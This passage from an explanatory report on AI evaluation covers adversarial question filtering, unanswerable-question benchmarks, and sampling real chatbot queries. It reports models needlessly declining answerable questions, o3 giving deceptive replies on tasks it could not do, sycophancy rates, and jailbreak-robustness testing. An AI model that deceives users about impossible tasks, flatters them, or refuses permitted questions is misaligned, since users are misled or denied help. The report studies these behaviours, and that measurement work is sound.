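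Wang and Lu's examples show why entropy alone is a poor guide to what a model knows. The questions supposedly beyond the model's knowledge include "Are there limits to human creativity?" and one about the challenges that telemedicine might face. Both have many reasonable answers, so even a well-informed model would be uncertain about its wording. The length of the reply probably matters too. A single choice among 100,000 words has an entropy of at most 17 bits, so a value of 170 must accumulate over many words, and open questions get long replies. Among the questions the model supposedly can answer is "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" Russia and Persia fought several wars, so the question is ambiguous, and low entropy shows only that the model settled on one reply. Wang and Lu also tested only small, older models. Their method could help suggest questions, but the answers would still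 have to be checked by a person or against a reliable source.

A safer automated approach starts with questions whose answers the evaluator already has. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* describes a bank of 791,060 facts that a language model drew from Arabic Wikipedia, each with a supporting sentence and a question in both Arabic and English. The researchers asked five open models every question eight times in each language. They classed a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. An evaluator can then pick questions from the unknown group. The researchers estimate that asking each question once, and repeating only those that the model did not clearly miss, would use two to six times less compute than asking everything eight times.

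The weak group needs particular care. When the same model answered again, 98.9% of unknown facts kept their label, but only 59.6% of weak ones did. A filter based on a single response will therefore keep or discard many weak questions by chance. The language of the test also matters. Llama 3.1 hedged on 51.5% of the facts it didn't know when asked in Arabic but on only 5.0% when asked in English, so testing it only in Arabic would badly overestimate how often it admits ignorance in English.

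### Collecting errors that users report

A developer can collect hard questions from its users instead of inventing them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares versions of GPT-5 from August and October 2025, still used SimpleQA to measure hallucination. For the hallucination chapters of its 2026 system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, removed identifying details and tested the new model on them. It measured the share of responses with any factual error, which it calls the response-level hallucination rate, and how often the model repeated the error that the user had flagged.

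OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on this test and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the clearest gains when the models had little time to reason. The test also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI describes the GPT-5.6 and Astra results in words and plots the rates in charts, but it has given a percentage for another model's improvement. According to FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, GPT-5.5 Instant cut inaccurate claims by 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged. This is a relative reduction, so it could mean a fall from 60% to about 38% or from 10% to about 6%.

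OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations will be much higher than in production. The test is realistic because its questions include the context that real users gave, and each error was bad enough for someone to report. But people can report only the errors they notice. A user who asks about an unfamiliar drug interaction may never learn that the reply was wrong, and these unnoticed errors may do the most harm.

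Chance also affects which conversations get flagged. Suppose GPT-5.5 makes a certain error in one of every ten replies to a question. A user who gets that reply may flag it, but GPT-5.5 would usually avoid the error if asked again. Developers should therefore compare a new model with a fresh run of the old one and not with the original conversation, in which the old model failed by definition. Even then, the new model has an advantage if the conversations came from the old one, because they were selected for the old model's failures. OpenAI says only that they came from "prior models", so readers cannot tell how much this contributes to Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports a broader complaint about the same system card from Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, who say that it does not always properly explain how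 OpenAI performed its evaluations.

### The dispute over adversarial collection

Supporters of adversarial collection point out that tests become too easy as models improve. Kiela and colleagues (2021) observed in *Dynabench* that models were quickly reaching excellent scores on standard benchmarks while still failing on simple examples and in real use. On their platform, people write examples that a current model gets wrong but other people get right. When a better model arrives, people can start a new round against it. New rounds are necessary because adversarial sets also become too easy. Sung and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached 80% accuracy after only 60% of the clues on TrickMe, a 2019 set of quiz questions that people wrote with a model's help.

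OpenAI's health tests show that an older benchmark can miss improvements that a newer one detects. On HealthBench, a test of replies to health questions, GPT-5 scored 57.7 and GPT-6 Astra 58.3 after an adjustment for length. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on how clinicians use the models, the score rose from 46.2 to 64.7. OpenAI says HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, the point at which random variation hides any further improvement.

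A hard set also gives developers more failures to study. If a model gets 95% of users' questions right, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 errors. GPT-4o got roughly 2,600 SimpleQA questions wrong, enough to compare its performance on dates and names, or on science and politics.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that benchmarks were failing but argued that adversarial collection does not address the causes. A high score should imply that a model is good at the task as a whole. Filtering removes the questions that the filtering model already answers well, even if they test a central part of the task. The remaining questions reflect one model's weaknesses at one moment and do not represent any natural population of questions.

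Filtering may also be unfair to the model used as the filter. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took existing tests of language understanding and used an algorithm to remove the items that a chosen model found easy, repeating this with 18 different models. Stronger filters produced harder tests, but the ranking of the models could be unstable and depended heavily on which one had done the filtering. The filtered tests also contained a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators had disagreed. In smaller experiments on questions that people had written to fool a particular model, scores fell for models in general, but most for the targeted model.

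The same effect appears in a safety test in a current system card. OpenAI measured how often Astra refused to help when given jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Other models had generated these prompts by attacking earlier versions of GPT. Those versions refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts targeted them. Astra may well be more robust, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

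Kiela and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They conceded that writing questions against a model can produce unnatural data, but said developers can combine it with data collected in other ways. They also admitted that nobody can filter against models that do not exist yet. They suggested that a group of different, reasonably good models might stand in for future ones, but did not guarantee it. This would work only if models tend to fail on the same questions.

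### Whether models fail on the same questions

The bank of Arabic Wikipedia facts is useful evidence here because the researchers did not filter it against the models they tested. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* reports that two models from different families missed largely the same facts. If one model missed a fact, another missed it 76% to 99% of the time. The two models had much less knowledge in common. Of the facts that at least one of them knew, both knew only 16% to 61%.

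The models missed many of the same facts, mostly because the facts were obscure. SimpleQA filtered its questions with OpenAI's models and found that Claude struggled too, but this overlap seems to give that method only limited support. Two models that each miss 90% of a question bank must miss many of the same questions. The tested models' misses overlapped 1.1 to 1.6 times as much as chance would produce, while the facts they knew overlapped 5 to 12 times as much. Knowing that one model had missed a fact improved predictions about another by 4 to 22 percentage points over assuming that it would miss everything. An evaluator who chooses obscure subjects therefore often adds little difficulty by also filtering questions with a model. Even among the most-viewed tenth of the facts, every model missed at least 58%.

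The filter can still distort a comparison. Suppose models A and B each know 100 of 1,000 facts, with 50 in common. The facts they miss overlap by 89% and the facts they know overlap by 33%, both within the ranges for the real pairs.

| Facts kept in the test | Number | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Those A misses | 900 | 0% | 5.6% |
| Those B misses | 900 | 5.6% | 0% |
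| Those at least one misses | 950 | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The two models know equally much, but whichever one filters the questions scores lower. The test is hard for both because their gaps in knowledge mostly overlap, but their ranking depends on the facts they do know, which differ. A low score for Claude on SimpleQA is therefore compatible with the kind of unfairness that Phang and colleagues found.

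Filtering with both models, and dropping only the facts that both know, makes their scores equal again. SimpleQA kept a question if at least one of four responses was wrong, a rule that would have worked this way if the four models had come from different companies. A model not used in the filter would still have some advantage. If model C also knows 100 facts, including 30 of the 50 that A and B share, it loses only those 30 and scores 7.4%.

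The evidence comes from testing five open models on one bank of very obscure facts. The automatic grader misjudged 5% to 13% of the answers, mostly by rejecting correct ones, so the gaps are somewhat smaller than they appear. The best models now answer most of SimpleQA Verified correctly. At that level of difficulty, they miss fewer of the same questions, so the choice of filter probably matters more.

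### Signs of a faulty stress test

Keeping only the questions a model fails raises the share of questions with mistakes in the answer key. Suppose trainers write 1,000 questions, 20 of which have a wrong or ambiguous answer in the key. A model gets 80% of the sound questions right but doesn't match the key on any of the 20 faulty ones, perhaps because its own answers are correct. An evaluator who keeps only the apparent failures will have 196 sound questions and 20 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 2% to 9%. This is why SimpleQA needed independent second answers, and it may partly explain why Phang and colleagues found so many disputed items in their filtered tests.

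Faulty questions distort scores more as models improve. If 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, they account for at most three of the 61 points that GPT-4o lost through wrong answers. For a model that misses only 6%, they could account for half. An evaluator should therefore recheck a random sample as well as the questions that the best models get wrong, where faults are most common. The answer key is especially suspect when strong models from several developers agree on a different answer, although they may all have learned the same popular error.

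Scores that stay low on a hard set while models improve elsewhere are another warning. OpenAI built HealthBench Hard from the HealthBench questions that models found most difficult. GPT-5 scored 34.7 on it and Astra 36.6, while Astra's gain on HealthBench Professional was almost ten times as large. Some of the points that models still miss on the hard set may be out of reach for any model, because of noise or disagreement among doctors about the right reply.

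A sudden rise in scores can mean that the answers have leaked. OpenAI put SimpleQA's questions and answers on GitHub, so later models may have been trained on them. To check, an evaluator can write new questions under the same rules, pass them through the same filter and compare scores on the two sets. A model that does much better on the published questions was probably trained on some of them. Artificial Analysis released only 600 of AA-Omniscience's 6,000 questions, so it can use the other 5,400 for this comparison.

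An evaluator can check whether a ranking depends on the filter by filtering the original pool again with a model from another developer, but only if the evaluator has saved the questions that the first filter rejected. If the ranking reverses, as it does for A and B, the test cannot show which of the two knows more.

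## Writing questions the model cannot answer

Every question in SimpleQA has an answer, so the test cannot show what a model does when a question has none. Testing that requires unanswerable questions, which are easy to write but hard to label. One good web page can support an answer, but to label a question unanswerable, an evaluator has to rule out every way the model might have learned or found an answer.

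### Six types of question and how to label them

A false-premise question, such as "When did George Orwell write 'The Adventures of Tom Sawyer'?", takes something untrue for granted. This example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models decline to answer when they should. One small model, OLMo 7B, replied that Orwell began the novel in 1938. A writer can create such a question by changing one part of a true statement (Mark Twain wrote the book) and keeping the source that contradicts the result. A second person should read the question and write down what is wrong with it. If they name a different fault from the one the writer intended, the grader needs to accept either.

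Other questions leave out a detail the answer depends on. A dog owner might ask how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. The evaluator can check that the question is correctly labeled unanswerable by trying two different weights. A 10 kg dog would get 50 mg and a 20 kg dog 100 mg, so the question has no single answer without the weight.

Evaluators often make unanswerable questions by deleting information from answerable ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) used school maths problems from which an earlier team had removed one variable each. However, a question may still be answerable after the deletion. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected a set of web search queries that were supposed to depend on an accompanying text, because many were answerable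 without it.

A writer who invents an entity, such as the Dresden underground railway in Giordano and Razniewski's test, should search for the exact name and close variants in several languages, because plausible names often turn out to be already in use. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes asking about each made-up concept twice, first whether it exists and then how people typically apply it. If a model rejects the concept the first time but explains its uses the second time, ignorance cannot explain the second answer.

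One example of a private fact is the time of the user's dentist appointment. The user has to confirm that the fact is not public, and the evaluator has to check that neither the prompt nor any stored notes about the user reveal it.

A question about the future, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics, needs less checking if nobody can know the answer yet. If the event has already happened, the evaluator must know the model's knowledge cutoff and have evidence that the answer changed after it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions about current affairs, and labelled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed between them.

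Finally, some questions have no known answer, such as who Jack the Ripper was. The evaluator needs expert sources that agree nobody knows. If most experts favour one answer, the question does not belong among the unanswerable ones, because a model that gives that answer with a caveat has done well.

### When a label stops being true

A question's label can become wrong even if the question doesn't change. The label on the 2050 Olympics question will be wrong once the organisers choose a host. AbstentionBench also asks when *Game of Thrones* is coming to Netflix, and the premise is false only until someone signs a deal to stream it there. Researchers may since have solved a problem that a 2023 test lists as unsolved. Even an invented theory can end up on web pages, because publishing the test puts its name online.

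The FreshQA labels from 2024 have the same problem. Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026, so it may well have learned what changed in late 2024. If the evaluator keeps the old label, a correct answer counts as a failure to abstain, and the models with the most recent knowledge lose the most marks. For a question about the current state of something, the evaluator should compare the answer at each model's cutoff with the answer on the day of the test. Storing a date and a reason with every label helps, as does searching again before each run.

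Search and access to the user's files change some labels at once. This table shows whether a model could answer.

| The user asks | From memory | With search | With search and the user's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won an election after the cutoff | No | Yes | Yes |
| When their dentist appointment is | No | No | Yes, if it is in their calendar |
| What dose to give a dog of unstated weight | No | No | Yes, if a vet's letter gives the weight |
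| How people apply an invented theory | No | No | No |
| When Orwell wrote "Tom Sawyer" | No | No | No |
| Who Jack the Ripper was | No | No | No |

In the last three rows, the label is still correct when the model can search, but the test is easier. A model that looks up the invented theory and finds nothing has a strong hint that the theory does not exist.

### Written and naturally occurring questions

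SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released in 2018, is an early large set of unanswerable questions. Crowd workers wrote more than 50,000 questions that a given Wikipedia paragraph seems to answer but does not. For example, one paragraph mentions University of Chicago events in January and May, and a question asks what the university holds every February. The question is unanswerable only from that paragraph, since a model might know of a February event from elsewhere. AbstentionBench reuses the question and instructs the model to rely only on the text provided.

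Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) built SelfAware from questions with no accompanying paragraph. They collected 1,032 questions with no agreed answer, many of them philosophical or subjective, and added 2,337 answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues left SelfAware out of their benchmark because it mixes several types of question without labelling them. A low score would not show which type a model handles badly.

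CREPE, by Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), found false presuppositions in 25% of questions that people had asked on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. People use that forum to ask about things they do not yet understand, so the rate would probably be much lower among requests to convert units or name a capital city.

Natural questions can also be unintentionally unclear. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, cite an earlier finding that more than half of the search queries in a widely used set are underspecified. One asks where "the new fallout game" takes place, and the answer depends on which game was new at the time. Cole and colleagues tested several ways to predict with a model which queries people had judged ambiguous. The best method was right 58% of the time, while calling every query ambiguous would have been right 53% of the time.

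The natural rate of unanswerable questions therefore depends heavily on the definition. It is above half if every underspecified query counts, but much lower if a query counts only when a sensible guess could mislead the user, because most people who ask about the new game would be happy with an answer about the latest one.

Written questions have more reliable labels, and the evaluator can write enough of each type. But their difficulty depends on how the writer made them. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on instructions to a robot, each paired with an image. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the scene, but 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. If a writer produces mostly missing-object questions because they are easier to invent, the test will make models look more careful than they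 are.

One compromise is to write questions that imitate common accidents. Anthropic used 500 prompts with missing context, such as an unfilled placeholder in a template, a missing attachment or a reference to an earlier conversation that never happened. Another 500 asked the model to use a tool it did not have. Anthropic chose prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 tended to invent things, and warns that this raises that model's error rate. Filtering causes the same unfairness in a set of hard questions.

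### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They made three more from maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question, and used the originals as answerable controls. The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions in six groups: unknown answers, false premises, out-of-date information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent.

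The subjective questions are unanswerable only in a loose sense. One example is "Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor?" The benchmark counts a reply as an abstention even if it names several people after calling the matter subjective. A model's overall score therefore depends partly on how much it hedges about matters of opinion.

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The researchers also measured accuracy on the answerable questions.

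A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample and identified 83% of the abstentions. It was also given a label showing whether the question called for an abstention. Its instructions say to rely mostly on the question and the reference answers, but the label may still have influenced its judgments, which would make the tested models look better than they are.

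The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average recall, 71%, and GPT-4o reached 69%. Size made almost no difference, as Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. The type of question mattered far more. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details.

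The most surprising result concerned reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models their developers had built them from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
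| s1.1 32B, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 24 points on average, although both reasoning versions were more accurate. One question given to s1.1 was how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall, but it left out the ladder's length. The model wrote in its reasoning that the length was missing, tried several possible lengths and then gave one of the four options as its final answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed level or fell. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear pattern. On graduate-level science questions, its recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

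Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, teaches models to answer even questions they cannot answer correctly. Their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence for the drop. In Tülu 3, a family of models with public checkpoints from each stage of training, the reinforcement learning stage lowered average recall by only one or two points. The two reasoning models in the table were trained to imitate the written reasoning of other models, so reinforcement learning could have affected them only indirectly.

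### Whether later models do better

OpenAI ran AbstentionBench on gpt-5-thinking in 2025 and reported a recall of 53%, compared with 44% for o3. It had trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting it could not do them. The gain was much larger on a test that resembled this training, in which OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. On that test, o3 gave deceptive replies 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking did so 9% of the time.

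Several studies from 2026 support the finding on reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Even though the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning versions handled unanswerable questions worse than answerable ones, while the ordinary versions handled them better. The reasoning models also did worse than 83 people who took a short version of the test. These models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but then kept reasoning. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* reports that higher reasoning levels made GPT-5.4 abstain less often.

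Results are more mixed on BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions that use real technical terms. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports rates of clear pushback from 2% for GPT-4o mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reasoning lowered the rate for several model families, though *BullshitBench v2*, an unsigned critique, attributes part of the drop to a scoring rule that disadvantages longer replies.

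Prompt wording can matter as much as the model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested leading models with images and text, and under a standard prompt they answered nearly all the unanswerable questions. A very strong instruction to abstain raised the abstention score from 1% to 41%. To learn how a product behaves, an evaluator should therefore test it with the product's own system prompt.

Reasoning does not have to make models worse at abstaining. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *c* for declining. The model scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above *c*. In ordinary reinforcement learning *c* is zero, so guessing never scores worse than declining. With *c* at 0.8, errors on competition maths problems fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct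 answers fell by only 3.1 points. These problems all have answers, so the result shows that a model can learn to recognise what it cannot solve. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping once they had found a gap, which also improved abstention on unanswerable questions.

### Why the share of answerable questions matters

Arena mentions no answerable controls for BullshitBench, so its scores cannot show which models also object to sound questions.

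The most useful control questions differ from the unanswerable ones in only one respect. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of requests for recommendations, has 400 such pairs, each with one sound request and one with a faulty premise. Eleven models caught the fault in 49.45% of the faulty requests and objected to 24 of the 4,400 sound ones (0.55%), so a general tendency to object cannot explain the faults they caught.

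Measuring rates this low takes many controls. A model that wrongly objects to 0.55% of sound requests has a 58% chance of objecting to none in a sample of 100. The evaluator might then incorrectly report that the model never makes this mistake.

The proportion of controls also matters. The table shows what would happen in sets of 10,000 questions if gpt-5-thinking, which has a recall of 53%, also declined 5% of answerable questions.

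| Share unanswerable | Correct abstentions | Needless abstentions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,650 | 250 | 91% |
| 25% | 1,325 | 375 | 78% |
| 2% | 106 | 490 | 18% |

The model behaves in the same way in every row. If *p* is the share of questions that are unanswerable, *r* the recall and *f* the rate of needless abstention, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

When unanswerable questions are rare, the rate of needless abstentions (*f*) affects precision more than recall (*r*) does. In the bottom row, perfect recall would raise precision only from 18% to 29%, while cutting needless abstentions from 5% to the 0.55% in *RPCBench* would raise it to 66%.

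Kirichenko and colleagues report precision close to 100% on most of their datasets and conclude that models rarely abstain too much. But precision depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable, and such questions are common in AbstentionBench. They made up 3,678 of 8,220 questions (45%) in a sample that Arora and colleagues used. A model with 66% recall and 95% precision on an evenly split set declines about 3.5% of the answerable questions. If only 2% of users' questions were unanswerable, the same model would have a precision of 28%, so most of the questions it declined would be answerable.

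Recall and the rate of needless abstention are each measured within one class of question, so they do not depend on the mix of classes. They can carry over from a balanced set to real use, but only if the questions in each class resemble the ones users ask. Recall does vary with the mix of question types within its class. With equal numbers of missing and ambiguous objects, the models in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* would have a recall of 22%, but if nine in ten cases were ambiguous, it would be about 6%. Evaluators should report recall for each type so that others can reweight it.

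Precision, F1, overall accuracy and the overall abstention rate do not carry over from the test set to real use. For the model in the table, F1 falls from 67% to 27% between the top and bottom rows. To recalculate these measures for real use, an evaluator needs a sample of real queries to estimate what share of users' questions are unanswerable.

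## Sampling the questions people really ask

Researchers can draw a representative sample from questions users have already asked, instead of writing new ones. They still have to decide whose questions to include and grade the replies without a ready-made answer key.

### From a population to an error rate

The evaluator starts by defining the target population by product, period, language and type of user. "What people ask ChatGPT" is too vague to sample from, so the evaluator might choose "every English message that users of the free version of ChatGPT sent in October 2026." Readers can then see that the results will not cover paying customers or companies that use the API.

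A narrow population is fine if readers know about it. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested prompts representative of "factuality-heavy" ChatGPT conversations, but warned that the error rates do not show how common errors are in production. The two rates can differ because most conversations are not heavy on facts.

The model should also be tested with the settings that users have. OpenAI ran its safety tests for that update at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for the vast majority of use. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) gives factuality results at maximum reasoning effort, which probably overstate how accurate the product is for most users.

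Next, the evaluator chooses whether to count single questions, turns (one user message and its reply) or whole conversations. Suppose that 900 conversations have one turn each, with errors in 2% of replies, and 100 have ten turns each, with errors in 6%. The error rate is 4.1% per turn. But if errors are independent, 6.4% of conversations contain at least one error, because each long conversation has ten replies that could be wrong. Even an evaluator who counts single turns should give the model the earlier turns, since a message such as "And in 1990?" is unclear without them.

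A sample of conversations also over-represents heavy users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots over time, analysed an enlarged version of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The researchers removed 3,099 internet addresses (under 0.2% of all addresses) that accounted for 677,000 conversations (21% of all conversations). To describe the typical user, an evaluator can sample users first and then one conversation from each.

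Drawing by chance means using a random number generator to pick the items, so that each has a known probability of being included. The logs contain replies from the model in use at the time. To test a new model, the evaluator keeps each conversation up to the last user message and has the new model write the reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes doing this with recent conversations between users and GPT-5.4 Thinking. These conversations don't perfectly match those users would have with the new model, because users wrote their later messages in response to the old one.

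A company can avoid that problem by sampling live replies. OpenAI did this in an early trial of gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, to measure sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing too readily. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. On a fixed set of prompts that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad reply, the sycophancy score fell by 64%.

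Evaluators should record everything they exclude before sampling. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with WildChat's 1,039,785 conversations and kept the 478,498 in English. It removed conversations that ended in an immediate refusal and those labelled adversarial, explicit or too ambiguous to classify, then drew 100,000 at random from the rest. Its results therefore describe ordinary English conversations. Excluding the refusals and the ambiguous conversations would harm a study of abstention, because a refusal may be the right response to an unanswerable question, and many such questions are probably among the ambiguous messages.

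Most chats do not ask for facts. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, ran a classifier on the opening messages of 1,000 conversations. Of the English ones, 6.3% asked for factual information and 61.9% asked for help with writing. But a request for an essay on Napoleon can produce a reply full of factual claims, so evaluators should look for claims in the replies, whatever the type of request. The GPT-5 system card includes instructions that OpenAI gave a grading model for this step, on public test prompts. The grader had to write each claim about the real world as a self-contained sentence, skip fiction, list repeated claims once and ignore anything irrelevant to the prompt.

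A reply that declines to answer contains no such claims and isn't counted in a claim-level rate, so the evaluator should report the abstention rate separately. People can also label each sampled question as answerable or unanswerable to estimate how common unanswerable questions are in real use.

To check those claims, OpenAI gave them in groups of ten to o3, an earlier reasoning model. It could run up to three web searches per claim and had to label each one true, false or unsure. An evaluator should publish the unsure share too. If 4% of claims are labeled false and 6% unsure, the real error rate could be from 4% to 10%, even if every true and false label is correct.

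The same labels can give different error rates, depending on whether the final calculation weights every claim equally or every reply equally. If one reply has one wrong claim out of two and another has one out of 18, then 10% of all the claims are wrong, but the average of the two replies' error rates is 28%.

### Where real questions come from

A developer's own logs come closest to the full population of questions people ask, but they still miss some. ChatGPT's logs don't include what people ask Claude or Gemini, or what they stopped asking ChatGPT after a few bad answers. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) points out that outsiders usually can't see these logs, so readers have to rely on the developer's account of how it drew the sample. The GPT-5 card calls its prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations but does not give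 their number, dates or languages.

WildChat is a public dataset of about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, collected between April 2023 and the end of April 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models, if they agreed to the publication of their chats. English made up 53% of the turns, Chinese 13% and Russian 12%.

Zhao and colleagues warn that many users probably worked in IT or came from the Reddit communities where people had shared the link. Users didn't need an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid elsewhere. Automatic filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, shows a distinct cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. People who would not publish their chats are missing, and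 they may be the ones with questions about their health or their employer. Even so, Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI found WildChat a useful guide to how often current models misbehave in ordinary chats.

Before chatbots, researchers took people's questions from search queries. Natural Questions, which Google released in 2019, contains more than 300,000 queries that people typed into its search engine. Annotators looked for the answer to each one on a Wikipedia page. Google kept only queries of at least eight words that several people had typed and that returned a Wikipedia page near the top of the results. This leaves out short queries, unusual ones and subjects that Wikipedia does not cover. The set has no follow-up questions, and people may word a search differently from a message to a chatbot.

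*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) takes its subjects, but not its questions, from real chats. The researchers used language models to extract the names of people, places, products and other things from English WildChat messages. They removed names with several meanings and names for which they could not collect any usable web pages. Of the 7,917 subjects left, 52% had no Wikipedia page among their sources. The researchers asked 15 models the same question about each subject: "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [entity]?"

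The models made more errors on subjects without a Wikipedia page, which a test built from Wikipedia would have missed. The benchmark covers the range of things people mention, but its average does not estimate how often users get wrong answers. Few users ask for a paragraph on everything a model knows about a subject, and some of the names may have come from code or documents that users pasted in. Each subject counts once, so Nigeria has the same weight as a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA. The two filters probably also make the benchmark easier than real use, since models can confuse people who share a name and may invent the most about subjects with no web pages.

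*WildHallucinations* also shows that a model's score can depend heavily on whether it counts claims or whole paragraphs. On the 5,891 subjects that all five leading models answered, the checker found support for 95.1% of GPT-4o's claims. But it found support for every claim in only 39.7% of GPT-4o's paragraphs, because a typical paragraph contained more than 25 claims.

### GPT-5's two sets of results

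OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 has results for o3 and its successor, gpt-5-thinking, on both representative and difficult prompts. It also has results for LongFact, which asks for detailed replies about concepts or objects, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. The figures for these come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

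| Prompts | Browsing | What counts as an error | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | On | Wrong claim | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| ChatGPT conversations | On | Reply with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |
| FActScore | On | Wrong claim | 5.7% | 1.0% | 82% |
| FActScore | Off | Wrong claim | 24.2% | 3.7% | 85% |
| SimpleQA | Off | Wrong answer | 46% | 40% | 13% |

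The error rates in the first and last rows fell by similar amounts, 8.2 and 6 percentage points, although the first looks like a large gain and the last a slight one. SimpleQA selected questions that GPT-4 models got wrong, so o3 started from a much higher error rate and a similar drop removed a smaller share of its errors. The difference in relative gains still needs explaining, because both models had plenty of errors left to remove on SimpleQA.

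Browsing explains only part of it, if any. On FActScore, turning browsing off raised o3's error rate from 5.7% to 24.2%, but gpt-5-thinking's relative advantage stayed almost the same. The two LongFact sets also show reductions of more than 80% with and without browsing. Browsing may matter more for real questions, however. On queries from ChatGPT users, OpenAI reports that 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained errors with search, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reduction of 31%. Without search, the rates were 12.0% and 12.7%, a reduction of 6%. The GPT-5 card reports results for ChatGPT prompts only with browsing and for SimpleQA only without it, so some of the 65% may come from better searching.

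The choice of what to count changes the size of the reduction but cannot explain the contrast between ChatGPT prompts and SimpleQA. Counting replies with a major error instead of wrong claims raises the reduction on ChatGPT prompts from 65% to 78%. On SimpleQA, each answer is a single claim, so both methods would give the same rate.

Most of the contrast therefore seems to come from the questions and the kind of reply they allow. A SimpleQA question asks for one obscure fact, and a model can avoid a wrong answer only by knowing the fact or by declining. gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and declined about 5% of the questions, while o3 got 54% right and declined almost none. An open-ended prompt lets the model leave out a doubtful date and still give a useful reply. OpenAI also says it focused on training the new models to make fewer errors on open-ended questions.

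A hard question set can reveal a large improvement. In the card's results for smaller reasoning models, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 75% for o4-mini to 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, while correct answers fell from 24% to 22%. The newer model declined to answer about half of the questions.

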